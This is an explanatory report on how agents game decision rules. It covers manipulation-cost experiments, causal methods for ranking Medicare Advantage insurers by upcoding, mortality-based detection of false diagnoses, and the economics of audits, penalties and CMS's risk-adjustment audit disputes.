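The error of 1.94 for the true costs is also unusually low, because gaming in this simulation helps to identify agents with high values of the first feature, who game most easily. In the 2025 text, Björkegren and colleagues use a similar simulation in which gaming ability is unrelated to the features. There, the standard rule's error is 4,198 and the cost-aware rule's is 6.9. The cost-aware rule still beats ignoring the data, which gives an error of about 10, but by a much smaller margin.

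These results are compatible with Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's proof that any mistake about the relative costs of different features can be disastrous. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld chose a population that would make the mistake harmful, which Björkegren and colleagues did not do. The simulated decisions are also graded payments, with no pass mark that a whole population might suddenly clear. When the true cost is half the assumed one, agents move twice as far as expected and their payments rise accordingly.

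The simulation covers only one population, so it can't show that a cost estimate within a factor of two is generally good enough. A decision-maker with its own data could run the same kind of simulation with different assumed costs to see how much they affect its rule's error.

### How far the method would carry over

The stakes in Kenya were low: average payments under the disclosed rules were less than $4 a week, and the income rule offered less than a cent for each extra call. With quadratic costs, a reward ten times as large should change behaviour ten times as much, but a large enough reward could make different methods worthwhile, such as the fraudster's 30 SIM cards. The experiment can't measure the cost of methods that nobody had a reason to try.

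Within the range of rewards that the app offered, behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply. People seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards, although the app offered few deductions. This difference matters for rules such as the one for income, which pays people to send fewer texts. In the model, sending 11 fewer texts is no harder than sending 11 more, but someone who sends only 5 a week can't cut back by 11.

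Each challenge lasted a week, and the complete rules were in use for only about two months. The focus groups may have helped participants learn faster, but outsiders had little time to develop tools for gaming the rules, as AI companies later did for cover letters. Manipulation costs might therefore be lower under a lasting rule than the experiment measured.

The rules were also simpler than many real ones. They used at most three features and paid a little more for each extra point. A lender that approves or rejects applications could still use the measured costs to help predict who would reach the cut-off, but Björkegren and colleagues did not test such a rule.

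Estimates from Nairobi may not apply elsewhere, or even in Nairobi once prices change. The cost of making a call depends partly on what the phone company charges, and people's ability to game the system depends on their skills and free time. A lender that moved into a rural area would probably need to measure manipulation costs again.

Finally, the method needs agents who agree to take part and respond as they normally would. The participants had little reason to hide how easily they could change their behaviour, because each reward expired after a week and holding back would have cost them money. A large health insurer deals with Medicare every year, so it could gain by holding back. If Medicare randomly varied what it paid for recording a diagnosis, the insurer might respond weakly to make gaming look more costly than it is. Insurers might also object to receiving different payments for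 similar patients. Björkegren and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such an experiment is probably not feasible in many settings. A regulator that can't vary the rewards has only data like the 24 calls at 2 shillings, which fit more than one manipulation cost.

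## What existing records reveal about willingness to game

A regulator that can't vary its payments may still have records on many organisations that respond to the same formula. Chang and colleagues propose comparing such records to rank Medicare Advantage insurers by their willingness to game, since researchers have no list of false diagnoses to learn from and auditors can't check every plan.

### One reporting rate, many explanations

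Take a single diagnosis, such as diabetes. A share $d_p^*$ of insurer $p$'s enrollees really have it, and the insurer chooses what share $d$ to report. In Chang and colleagues' model, it chooses the $d$ that maximises

$$R(d) - \lambda_p\, c(d - d_p^*),$$

where $R$ is the payout and $c$ is the cost of over-reporting. The functions $R$ and $c$ are the same for all insurers. Each extra diagnosis brings in either the same amount as the last or a little less, while the cost starts at zero and rises more and more steeply. Only $\lambda_p$, the gaming deterrence parameter, measures an insurer's reluctance to game. It could be high because the insurer fears penalties, has scruples, or lacks the staff to search for diagnoses.

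The insurer stops adding diagnoses when the next one would cost as much as it brings in. At that point $R'(d) = \lambda_p\, c'(d - d_p^*)$, so

$$\lambda_p = \frac{R'(d)}{c'(d - d_p^*)}.$$

The regulator sees the reported rate $d$ but not the true rate $d_p^*$. Suppose the payout equals the reported rate and the cost of gaming is $\lambda_p$ times the square of the over-reporting, $d - d_p^*$. Then $\lambda_p$ is 1 divided by twice the over-reporting, so an insurer that reports 10% could have a high or low $\lambda_p$, depending on its true rate.

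| True rate | Over-reporting | Deterrence parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 5 |
| 5% | 5 points | 10 |
| 9% | 1 point | 50 |
| 10% | None | No finite value |

A reported rate of 10% is consistent with any parameter value of 5 or more. Chang and colleagues prove that, in general, one reported rate gives a lower bound on the parameter, and that nothing tighter is possible without more information.

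They use an example to show why a regulator shouldn't rank insurers by this bound. Insurer 1 has a parameter of 10 and fairly healthy enrollees, with a true rate of 5%. It over-reports by 5 points, so it reports 10%. Insurer 2 has a parameter of 30 and a true rate of 12%. It over-reports by only 1.7 points but reports about 14%. The lower bounds are 5 for Insurer 1 and 3.66 for Insurer 2, so Insurer 2 looks more willing to game even though it games less. This will happen whenever the less willing insurer has enough sick enrollees, because the bound falls as the reported rate rises, whatever the true rate is.

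Outside information about the true rate would help. If a medical survey showed that between 4% and 6% of Insurer 1's enrollees had diabetes, its parameter would have to be between 8.3 and 12.5. Chang and colleagues consider this approach but doubt that a regulator would know the payout and cost functions well enough to use it. However, a regulator with such a survey wouldn't need the cost function to correct the payment, because it would already know that Insurer 1 over-reports by 4 to 6 points.

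### What another insurer would have reported

Chang and colleagues' main theorem is that, of two insurers with the same true rate, the one with the lower parameter reports more, unless both report that every patient has the condition. This is because the next diagnosis pays both insurers the same, but the cost feels smaller to the one with the lower parameter. A regulator could therefore rank two insurers if it knew what each would have reported for the other's patients.

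That is a causal question in which the insurer is the treatment and the recorded diagnosis is the outcome. Patients aren't assigned to insurers at random, so the regulator has to compare similar patients across insurers. Suppose the true rate in the example is 4% among healthy enrollees and 14% among frail ones. Insurer 1's enrollees are 10% frail and Insurer 2's are 80% frail, which gives the overall true rates of 5% and 12%.

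| Share reported to have diabetes | Healthy enrollees | Frail enrollees | All enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 9.0% | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| Insurer 2 | 5.7% | 15.7% | 13.7% |

Insurer 2 reports more diabetes overall, but Insurer 1 reports 3.3 points more in each group, and this reveals the true ranking. With many patient characteristics, Chang and colleagues do the same thing using a statistical model:

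1. Fit a model that predicts, from a patient's characteristics and insurer, whether the records will contain the diagnosis.
2. For each pair of insurers, use the model to predict what each would report for the same patients.
3. Average the difference between the two predictions.
4. Sort the insurers by these differences.

The estimates don't have to be exact. If none of them is wrong by more than 1 point, the method correctly orders every pair of insurers whose true difference is more than 1 point. For the same reason, the method also works when insurers slightly miscalculate their most profitable rate.

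The differences also contain more information than the ranking. In the example, Insurer 2 would have reported 6.7% for Insurer 1's patients. The model assumes that no insurer reports less than the truth, so the true rate among these patients is at most 6.7%. Insurer 1 must over-report by at least 3.3 points, and its parameter must lie between 5 and 15. Chang and colleagues use the differences only for ranking, but under their assumptions a regulator could also use them to calculate a minimum number of false diagnoses. The minimum is zero when all insurers game equally, because their reports then don't differ.

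### A test with simulated agents

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true parameters. Each dataset had 20 agents with 500 observations each. They varied how much the agents' populations differed, and gave the healthiest patients to the agents most willing to game. This confounding makes a ranking by reported rates misleading.

Near the strongest confounding tested, a regulator who audited the top seven agents in the best causal ranking would find, on average, 86% of the five worst offenders. Auditing the top seven from a nearest-neighbour detector, which looks for unusual data points, would find 52%, and auditing seven at random would find 35%. The detector does badly because a false diagnosis may not look unusual, as when a 75-year-old without diabetes is given a diabetes code.

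Without confounding, this causal method lost its advantage. The table shows the share of the five worst offenders found, averaged over all possible numbers of audits. Auditing in random order scores about 0.47.

| Causal method | No confounding | Strongest confounding |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all agents, reweighted to make their patients comparable | 0.614 | 0.837 |
| A neural network with a separate output for each agent | 0.755 | 0.696 |
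| A model of what patient characteristics leave unexplained | 0.728 | 0.635 |

The nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.648 when there was no confounding, slightly better than the first method but worse than the other two. A regulator with real data would not know how strong the confounding was, so it couldn't be sure which causal method to use.

The simulation also favours the causal methods because it satisfies all their assumptions. Only two patient characteristics matter, and the methods use data on both. Chang and colleagues chose the parameters by hand so that a ranking by reported rates would work under weak confounding and fail under strong confounding. The test therefore shows that causal methods can work when their assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that they find fraud in practice.

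The settings printed in the paper also can't have produced these results. The payout is the logarithm of the reported rate, and no deterrence parameter is above 0.3. An agent already close to reporting 100% would gain about 1 per unit of further increase and lose at most 0.6, so all agents would report every patient and no method could rank them. The paper also lists 21 parameters for 20 agents. Chang and colleagues have published their code, which should show what they ran.

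### A ranking of American states

Chang and colleagues tested their approach on real data from 37,893 traditional Medicare enrollees. Claims from private insurers would have been ideal but are not widely available. They treated the 50 states and the District of Columbia as the agents. The characteristics were each patient's age, sex, race and diagnoses in 2018, and the outcome was a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. Since nobody knows which states game more, they compared the resulting ranking with 104 statistics about the states' healthcare systems.

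The share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers that are for-profit had the strongest positive correlation, 0.294 (p = 0.036), followed by the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals, at 0.272 (p = 0.053). Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers. Chang and colleagues consider this encouraging because earlier research had linked for-profit hospitals to exaggerated diagnoses.

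This is very weak evidence. Chance alone would produce about five p-values below 0.05 in 104 comparisons, roughly half of them for positive correlations, and only one positive correlation passed that threshold. The four for-profit statistics are also not independent, since two of them measure almost the same thing about hospitals. The sample is small, with an average of 743 enrollees per state. If 10% of enrollees have the diagnosis, chance would typically move a state's rate by about 1 percentage point, which could easily reorder states with similar rates. Chang and colleagues call the study exploratory and acknowledge that many of the correlations are not statistically significant.

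The ranking also may not measure gaming at all. Chang and colleagues argue that doctors in traditional Medicare may add diagnoses to justify more services, but most payments there don't depend on the recorded diagnoses. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, treats traditional Medicare records as data that nobody has a reason to falsify. If that is right, the state ranking must reflect something other than gaming.

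Regional habits may also explain some differences in recorded diagnoses. The Incidental Economist's *Medicare Advantage upcoding* describes research on traditional Medicare that compared regions by how intensively doctors practise. Patients in the most intensive regions were twice as likely to have three or more recorded chronic conditions as those in the least intensive, with no evidence that more people were ill. A method that counts every unexplained difference as gaming would rank the most intensive regions highest for gaming.

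### Where the assumptions could fail

Insurers can also report different rates for similar patients without lying. An insurer that screens more people will find more real diabetes, and one that helps its enrollees lose weight may have less to report. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores such differences in the quality of care. An audit could clear an insurer that reported more diabetes only because it screened thoroughly, but the insurer would still bear the cost of the audit, and the auditors would have less time for other insurers.

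The method also assumes that the data include every characteristic that affects both a patient's choice of insurer and their health. If people with a family history of diabetes prefer a certain plan, and the records don't include family history, that plan will seem to over-report. Nobody can verify this assumption from the records alone.

The characteristics may themselves be false, because the method uses last year's diagnoses to find similar patients, and for most enrollees the same insurer reported those diagnoses too. Suppose Insurer 1 had recorded half of its healthy enrollees as frail the year before. More than half of its enrollees would then appear frail, and only 10.8% of this group would have a diabetes diagnosis, compared with 15.7% of Insurer 2's frail enrollees. Insurer 1 would appear to report less diabetes than Insurer 2 would have for patients who seemed equally sick, and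 the ranking would reverse. An insurer that exaggerates everything every year could therefore look better than one that has only just started exaggerating.

The model assumes that insurers share the same payouts and costs, but it can still account for some differences in cost. If gaming costs one insurer twice as much at every level, its deterrence parameter is twice as high. The parameter therefore reflects both how easy gaming is for an insurer and how willing the insurer is to do it, much like gaming ability in the economic models. Differences in payouts are a problem, because an insurer that earns twice as much per diagnosis will over-report by as much as another with half its deterrence parameter. Chang and colleagues exclude patients who also have Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, because Medicare uses a different payment formula for them.

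When insurers' costs of over-reporting rise at different rates, the ranking depends on the size of the payment. Suppose one insurer's cost grows with the square of its over-reporting and another's with the cube, and they now over-report by 5 and 4 points. If Medicare halved the payment for the diagnosis, the first would over-report by 2.5 points and the second by 2.8, reversing the ranking.

### Traditional Medicare as a benchmark

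If a regulator had one insurer that never gamed, it could measure the full amount of over-reporting by comparing other insurers' reporting for similar patients with that insurer's. Health economists often use traditional Medicare as the benchmark. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* finds that in 2021 the average risk score at UnitedHealth Group was 0.28 higher than it would have been if its plans had recorded diagnoses as traditional Medicare does, on a scale where an average score is about 1. The difference at Kaiser Permanente was only slight. The comparison gives amounts as well as a ranking, although unmeasured differences in patients' health may have affected it.

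Traditional Medicare's records are incomplete, however. The Incidental Economist cites a finding from 1998 that only 61% of patients with a diagnosis of quadriplegia in one year had it in their records the next year, although the condition is usually permanent. An insurer that recorded every case correctly would seem to exaggerate by comparison. Enache and Rose (2026), in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, propose to measure how often diagnoses that should persist disappear from traditional Medicare's records and to adjust the comparison by that share. They also measure how quickly new diagnoses appear during the year, so that a regulator can notice a change in behaviour soon after changing the payment formula.

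Enache and Rose point out that researchers have no individual-level data showing which diagnoses are false, so they built software that simulates such data from older Americans' accounts of their own health in a national survey. In these simulations, missing diagnoses had little effect on their estimates but a larger effect on estimates from a method similar to one that policymakers widely use. The software would also allow a more demanding test of Chang and colleagues' ranking than data generated from that group's own model. A method that passes could still fail on real insurers whose behaviour differs from the simulation.

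### Using deaths to identify false diagnoses

A false diagnosis raises a plan's payment without making anyone ill, so it should not change the plan's death rate. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* uses death rates to work out how much plans inflate their risk scores. For 2014, it estimates average inflation of 8.4%, and between 3.4% and 12.7% for the eight largest insurers.

Zapzalka and colleagues apply the same idea to individual diagnoses. They estimate what share of an insurer's reported cases of a condition are false, using data from traditional Medicare to learn how much the condition really raises the risk of death. If $\tau'$ is the real effect for patients like those with a reported diagnosis, $\tau$ is the effect that appears in the insurer's records, and $\delta'$ is the real effect for patients like those without a reported diagnosis, the share of false diagnoses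 is

$$\frac{\tau' - \tau}{\delta'}.$$

For example, suppose a condition raises the risk of dying within a year from 5% to 25% for everyone who has it. If 20% of an insurer's patients with the diagnosis die within a year, compared with 5% of those without it, the apparent effect is 15 points instead of 20, so a quarter of the diagnoses must be false. If the insurer reports the condition for 10% of its enrollees and misses no real cases, the true rate is 7.5%. The regulator in Chang and colleagues' model did not know this rate. With the simple payout and cost functions used above, the insurer's deterrence parameter would be exactly 20.

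Zapzalka and colleagues study people who had just switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan, because their earlier diagnoses date from before the switch and the new insurer could not have exaggerated them. They found no significant sign of false reports for two conditions that insurers have no reason to exaggerate because they don't affect payments. For two conditions that do affect payments, they estimated misreporting rates significantly above zero. One was protein-calorie malnutrition, which Medicare has since removed from its formula. For the other, they also estimated rates for individual insurers, and two out of five were significantly above zero.

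These results are more convincing than the state ranking because the method passed a check it could have failed. Its weakest assumption is that a diagnosis means the same thing in both kinds of insurance. If a private plan finds milder cases through careful screening, fewer of those patients will die. Suppose half of the plan's cases are mild and raise the risk of death by only 10 points. The apparent effect is again 15 points, and the method produces an estimate that a quarter of the diagnoses are false, although all of them are real. Missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare lower the estimated share of false diagnoses, because some patients who seem healthy are ill, which makes the real effect look smaller. The published version, *Disentangling misreporting from genuine adaptation in strategic settings*, claims to separate false reports from genuine changes in health, but early detection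 is still hard to distinguish from exaggeration.

The method also works only for conditions that measurably affect the risk of death. Zapzalka and colleagues analyzed only conditions that raise this risk by more than 10 percentage points, which would exclude many common diagnoses.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* shows how to estimate what drives agents' choices when a decision-maker sees both their original and altered features. The method lists a few changes that each agent could have made and estimates the parameters that best explain the changes they chose. A Medicare auditor sees both kinds of features when it compares medical charts with submitted diagnoses, but only for the patients it audits.

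### Who games and what to pay

Medicare can use Chang and colleagues' ranking to decide which insurers to inspect first. They present the ranking as an alternative to designing incentives, but Medicare still has to choose how much to pay for a diabetes diagnosis every year, and the ranking doesn't determine that amount.

Medicare has changed its payment formula to discourage gaming without knowing manipulation costs. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil et al., 2026) describes two recent changes. Medicare stopped paying for diagnoses of protein-calorie malnutrition and angina pectoris, a type of chest pain, partly because insurers could exaggerate them. It also gave diabetes with complications the same weight as diabetes without them. Insurers no longer gain by falsely reporting malnutrition, angina or diabetic complications, so neither change requires an estimate of manipulation costs.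 However, Medicare now underpays insurers whose patients really do have complications.

Kaur and colleagues study how to limit this loss and prove that removing the diagnoses that are easiest to exaggerate is generally not the best policy. If such a diagnosis predicts spending well, keeping it with a lower weight can be better. A regulator should remove it if a harder-to-exaggerate diagnosis contains much the same information. Removal also makes sense when the remaining diagnoses differ greatly in how easy they are to exaggerate, because the standard method for shrinking weights penalizes them all equally and can't target the easiest ones.

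The basic version of Kaur and colleagues' model assumes that all organisations have the same costs. A uniform deduction from every payment would then cancel the effect of gaming, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, but the standard formulas they study do not include one. Their recommendations are therefore most useful when insurers differ. They report that removing diagnoses and shrinking weights also help when costs differ or are uncertain.

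Chang and colleagues' method could help with this kind of design. Frankel and Kartik's best weight depends on how much gaming ability varies between agents. If the payout is linear and the cost of gaming is quadratic, the differences in what insurers would report for the same patients measure that variation. Medicare could use these differences to decide how far to reduce the weight on each diagnosis. It would still have to assume how insurers respond to a new payment, because records from a single payment level can't reveal the shape of the cost function.

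Using the ranking for inspections would also create a new incentive. In Chang and colleagues' model, insurers care about payouts and costs, and the ranking affects neither. If insurers knew that a high rank would bring auditors, those most willing to exaggerate would face a higher expected cost and might exaggerate less. They could also try to move down the ranking by recording more illness the year before, which would raise their payments too. Medicare could reduce this problem by ranking insurers only on people who had just joined from traditional Medicare, but an insurer that knew this could report accurately for new members and exaggerate for everyone else.

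## Audits and penalties as deterrents

An insurer that expects an audit and a fine has a reason to report accurately even if exaggeration costs it nothing. A regulator that can verify reports may therefore deter gaming without knowing manipulation costs, whether it audits insurers at random or those at the top of a ranking.

Let $g$ be what an agent gains by gaming and $c$ its manipulation cost, leaving out any risk of punishment. The decision-maker audits with probability $p$ and imposes a penalty $F$, which includes any money the agent has to give back. If every audit of a gaming agent uncovers the gaming, an agent that cares only about its average profit stays honest when

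$$g \le c + pF.$$

Suppose an agent gains $3,000 by gaming and the penalty for being caught is $10,000. If the decision-maker knows that gaming costs the agent $2,000, the expected penalty only has to cover the remaining $1,000, which requires auditing 10% of agents. If the cost is unknown, it could be zero, so the decision-maker has to audit 30%. With 1,000 agents and audits at $500 each, deterrence costs $50,000 in the first case and $150,000 in the second. Both are less than the $3 million the agents could take if there were no audits.

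The 30% audit rate works for any distribution of manipulation costs because nobody's cost is below zero, so the decision-maker doesn't need a menu of contracts to learn each agent's cost. Assuming that manipulation costs nothing is also safer when setting an audit rate than when setting a pass mark. A pass mark set high enough to account for agents who can easily game it rejects qualified agents who can't, while unnecessary audits mainly waste money, as long as they are accurate.

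Audits can also measure the unknown costs. Suppose the decision-maker audits a random 10% of one group and 20% of another, and agents know their group's rate. Agents with costs between $1,000 and $2,000 will game in the first group but not in the second. The difference between the two groups in the share of audited agents found gaming therefore estimates the share of agents with costs in that range.

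### What can break the condition

The table shows the audit rate needed to deter gaming that brings in $3,000. Unless otherwise noted, the penalty is $10,000 and audits are error-free.

| Situation | Known cost of $2,000 | Cost may be zero |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10% | 30% |
| Penalty of $100,000 | 1% | 3% |
| Audits uncover gaming half the time | 20% | 60% |
| Audits wrongly penalise 5% of honest agents they examine | 10.5% | 31.6% |
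| Penalty is only repayment of the $3,000 | 33% | 100% |
| Penalty capped at $2,500 | 40% | Impossible |

Audits may miss gaming because the truth can be hard to verify. If they uncovered gaming less than 30% of the time, even auditing everyone would not deter an agent with no manipulation cost, because its average penalty would be below $3,000. Medicare's auditors check whether medical records support a diagnosis, so they can catch an insurer that invents a code but may miss an exaggeration that a doctor has also written in the patient's chart. With test coaching, an auditor has nothing to find because the student really did get the score.

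The last row of the table comes closest to supporting Chang and colleagues' claim of infeasibility. The law or the agent's ability to pay may limit the penalty. A decision-maker who knows that gaming costs $2,000 can still deter it by auditing 40% of agents. But if the cost might be zero, no audit rate guarantees deterrence, because an agent with no cost would keep $500 even if an audit were certain. The decision-maker then has to reduce the gain from gaming or accept some gaming.

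Audits that wrongly find gaming make honesty less attractive, because honest agents may be penalised too. With 1,000 honest agents, an audit rate of 31.6% and a 5% chance of a mistake per audit, about 16 agents would wrongly pay $10,000. If the decision-maker knew that gaming cost $2,000, it would need about a third as many audits and would wrongly penalise about five agents, so not knowing the cost harms honest agents as well. Raising the penalty to $100,000 would allow fewer audits and fewer mistakes, but each mistake would cost ten times as much, leaving the average loss per honest agent at $158.

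Agents respond to the audit rate they expect, which may differ from the real one. Suppose gaming costs nothing and a 30% audit rate is just enough to deter it. If agents' guesses about the rate are spread evenly between 10% and 50%, half of them will game even if the true rate is 30%. A decision-maker can correct these guesses by publishing the rate, if agents believe it, while keeping secret whom it will audit and when. But agents who have not seen anyone pay a penalty for years have little reason to believe an announcement.

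### How much Medicare overpays

Economists call it upcoding when an insurer or doctor reports extra or more severe diagnoses to raise a payment. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) measured it by tracking the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county as more people joined private plans. Joining a plan doesn't make anyone sicker, so if the county's average rises with private enrollment, the plans must be recording more illness for the same people. Geruso and Layton found that private enrollees had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare.

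The difference was larger where insurers and healthcare providers were more closely integrated. An insurer that owns a medical practice can more easily get its doctors to record every diagnosis that raises its payments, so this is some evidence that insurers differ in their ability to game. Like other measures of extra coding, the estimate includes accurate diagnoses.

MedPAC estimated in March 2026 that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14%, more on people in private plans in 2026 than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare. Extra coding adds $22 billion. Favourable selection, the tendency of private plans to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, adds $57 billion. (The parts add up to more than the total because, without either effect, private plans would have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.) Auditing diagnoses can't recover the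 $57 billion, because a plan can attract such people without reporting anything false.

A year earlier, MedPAC had projected an excess of 20%. It attributes the fall mainly to a new payment formula, phased in from 2024 to 2026, and to newer data showing slower growth in risk scores. MedPAC estimates that the formula reduced the difference in coding by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years. A formula that pays less for easily exaggerated diagnoses lowers $g$ in the deterrence condition. If gaming brought in $1,500 instead of $3,000, an audit rate of 15% would deter even agents with no manipulation cost.

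In a competing analysis, the leaders of Medicare's agency put the difference in coding at only 1.5–2%, according to *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the Better Medicare Alliance, which promotes private plans. Audits have the advantage of not depending on which estimate is right, because they check individual records instead of estimating what traditional Medicare would have recorded.

### Audits that collect little

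The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, audits private plans by asking for the medical records of a sample of enrollees. In *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), a memo to insurers dated 27 January, the agency acknowledged that its last significant recovery was for 2007 payments. It cited federal estimates that unsupported diagnoses may lead to about $17 billion in overpayments a year. Audits for 2011 to 2013 had found overpayment rates of 5% to 8%, but CMS had still not begun to collect the money.

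Such a delay weakens the penalty because an insurer that can earn 5% a year and owes no interest loses only 48 cents in present value for each dollar it repays 15 years later. These audits are also designed to recover overpayments without adding a fine. If repayment is the only penalty, an insurer that can manipulate at no cost loses nothing by trying, even if an audit is certain and immediate.

In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit all eligible contracts and work quickly through payment years 2018 to 2024. It would examine 35 to 200 enrollees per contract. After insurers complained about the workload, CMS gave them back the five months they had to submit records, which it had cut to three, and promised to start new rounds about every three months, on a published calendar. It kept a limit of two records for each diagnosis under review, though one valid record is enough to support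 the payment.

Samples of this size deter gaming only if CMS can extrapolate the results to the whole contract. Suppose a contract has 50,000 enrollees and the average payment per enrollee is $16,242 a year, as MedPAC projects for 2026. If an audit of 200 enrollees finds that 5% of the money was overpaid, CMS would recover about $162,000 from the sample alone, or about $41 million with extrapolation. A false diagnosis worth $3,000 has a 0.4% chance of being in the sample, so without extrapolation the insurer expects to repay $12 for it.

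CMS issued a rule in January 2023 that provided for extrapolation from payment year 2018 onward and, as AHA's *CMS finalizes rule on Medicare Advantage risk adjustment data validation* explains, removed the fee-for-service adjuster, a correction for errors in traditional Medicare's own records. Insurers consider the adjuster essential because audits without it can leave them underpaid. Suppose diabetes adds $3,000 to a patient's costs, but one in ten diabetes codes in traditional Medicare is wrong and belongs to someone with no extra costs. The average extra cost per code is then $2,700, which is what a formula based on these data pays. An insurer with the same error rate gets $270,000 for 100 codes, exactly what its 90 real cases cost. If an audit takes back the payments for the ten wrong codes, the insurer keeps only $243,000.

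America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), a trade group, argues in a court brief that leaving out the adjuster violates basic actuarial principles. The example supports this argument in the case of insurers that make no more errors than traditional Medicare. But an adjuster would also let an insurer game up to that error rate without repaying anything.

On 25 September 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana. According to Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025), the judge ruled on procedural grounds and did not decide whether the rule itself was sound. Groom Law Group's *Court rules that CMS cannot extrapolate Medicare Advantage risk adjustment audit results* concludes that CMS must continue its audits of about 550 contracts for 2019 without extrapolation and with the adjuster. The government appealed on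 21 November 2025 but told insurers it would comply with the order in the meantime. The parties and their supporters were still filing briefs in May 2026, according to Georgetown Law's record of the appeal, *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*.

CMS tried again on 16 November 2026 with a proposal that covers several health programmes. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that CMS expects the audit changes to bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year. The changes are not yet final, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* that the wider proposal would also require private plans to report providers they suspect of fraud.

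CMS's forecasts suggest that neither the 2023 rule nor the new proposal would take away the whole gain from exaggerating diagnoses. RISE's *Federal judge vacates 2023 RADV final rule* reports that the agency expected the 2023 rule to recover $4.7 billion through 2032. Spread over ten years, that is less than 3% of the $17 billion that unsupported diagnoses may cost each year. The new proposal's $9 billion is about half of that $17 billion. An insurer that could exaggerate at no cost would still profit on average, unless it also feared other penalties.

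*Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports on a Florida healthcare provider that, according to the Justice Department, made up diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024. Humana bought the provider the following year. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes two audits by the health department's inspector general, which found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. A $542 million settlement could worry any insurer, but how much it deters them depends on how likely they think a similar case is. Invented codes are also easier to prove than generous readings of a real patient's symptoms.

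### Hospital audits that changed behaviour

Medicare has had more success with audits of hospitals. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied a large programme in which auditors looked for unnecessary hospital admissions and reclaimed the payments. Heavily audited hospitals could differ from others in many ways, so Shi compared neighbouring hospitals with different audit contractors, some much more aggressive than others. Shi also compared patients who arrived just before midnight with those who arrived just after, because a rule made admissions in one group more likely to be audited.

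Medicare saved $24 to $29 for each dollar it spent on monitoring. Most of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer patients rather than from reclaimed payments. Shi found no evidence that the affected patients' health suffered, which suggests that hospitals mostly gave up care of little value. A regulator that judged the programme by the money it reclaimed would have missed most of the benefit, and would have seen no benefit at all if deterrence had worked perfectly.

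Auditors could judge from the records whether a hospital admission was necessary, and Medicare could withhold or take back the payment if it wasn't, so Medicare didn't need to estimate what an unnecessary admission cost each hospital to arrange. Medicare has been slow to collect overpayments found in Medicare Advantage audits, and since the court ruling those audits have also lacked extrapolation from the sampled records to a plan's other payments.

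Hospitals also spent money on compliance. In an early draft, *The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers* (2021), Shi estimated that they spent $173 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. The published abstract no longer gives this figure, but reports that most of the administrative costs came at the start and included technology for assessing whether care was necessary. By the later estimate of savings, Medicare spent $34 to $42 per $1,000 saved. If the early figure is roughly right, hospitals spent about four times as much as Medicare, and honest hospitals presumably paid some of it. The deterrence condition doesn't include hospitals' compliance spending.

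### Agents who learn how enforcement works

The basic condition treats the chance that an audit uncovers gaming as fixed, but agents can learn to pass audits. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) describes a randomised experiment with Chilean vendors who illegally sold Pacific hake, a critically endangered fish. Some vendors faced inspections and penalties, and the researchers varied how often inspectors came and how predictable their visits were. A separate campaign discouraged consumers from buying the fish. Mystery shoppers posing as customers checked daily what vendors were selling, so the results didn't depend on what vendors let inspectors see.

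In the later version, *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019), unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones, but frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones. The researchers had expected frequent visits to stop vendors from moving illegal sales to other days and markets, but vendors who saw inspectors more often learned faster how to exploit loopholes. The consumer campaign achieved two thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government later expanded the campaign because it was easier to run.

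More audits can weaken deterrence if agents learn from them how to hide gaming. Suppose a decision-maker raises its audit rate from 30% to 60%, and agents learn so much from the extra audits that the chance of an audit detecting gaming falls from 100% to 40%. The chance of a penalty then falls from 30% to 24%. With a penalty of $10,000, the expected loss is $2,400, which no longer deters an agent who can gain $3,000 at no cost.

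Medicare's published audit calendar is probably less harmful than predictable inspections at a fish market. The audits examine past years, so an insurer that knows when the next round begins can't change the diagnoses it has already submitted. But it could still learn from each round which diagnoses auditors question and what evidence they accept, then make sure future charts contain that evidence.

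In Colombia, learning how a poverty score was calculated helped officials to game it. The government used the score, which was based on household interviews, to decide who could receive social benefits. If nobody manipulates a score, about as many households should fall just on the eligible side of the cut-off as just on the other side. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp jump in the distribution of scores appeared exactly at the cut-off when the government released the scoring formula to local officials. Even before that, some politicians had timed the interviews around local elections.

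The jump shows that someone changed scores, but not whose. It could still save an auditor money by narrowing the search to households just on the eligible side of the cut-off. If these were a tenth of all households, an auditor could revisit 30% of them by revisiting only 3% of all households. But officials who learned where the auditor was looking could give favoured households scores further from the cut-off, just as fish vendors adapted to inspections.

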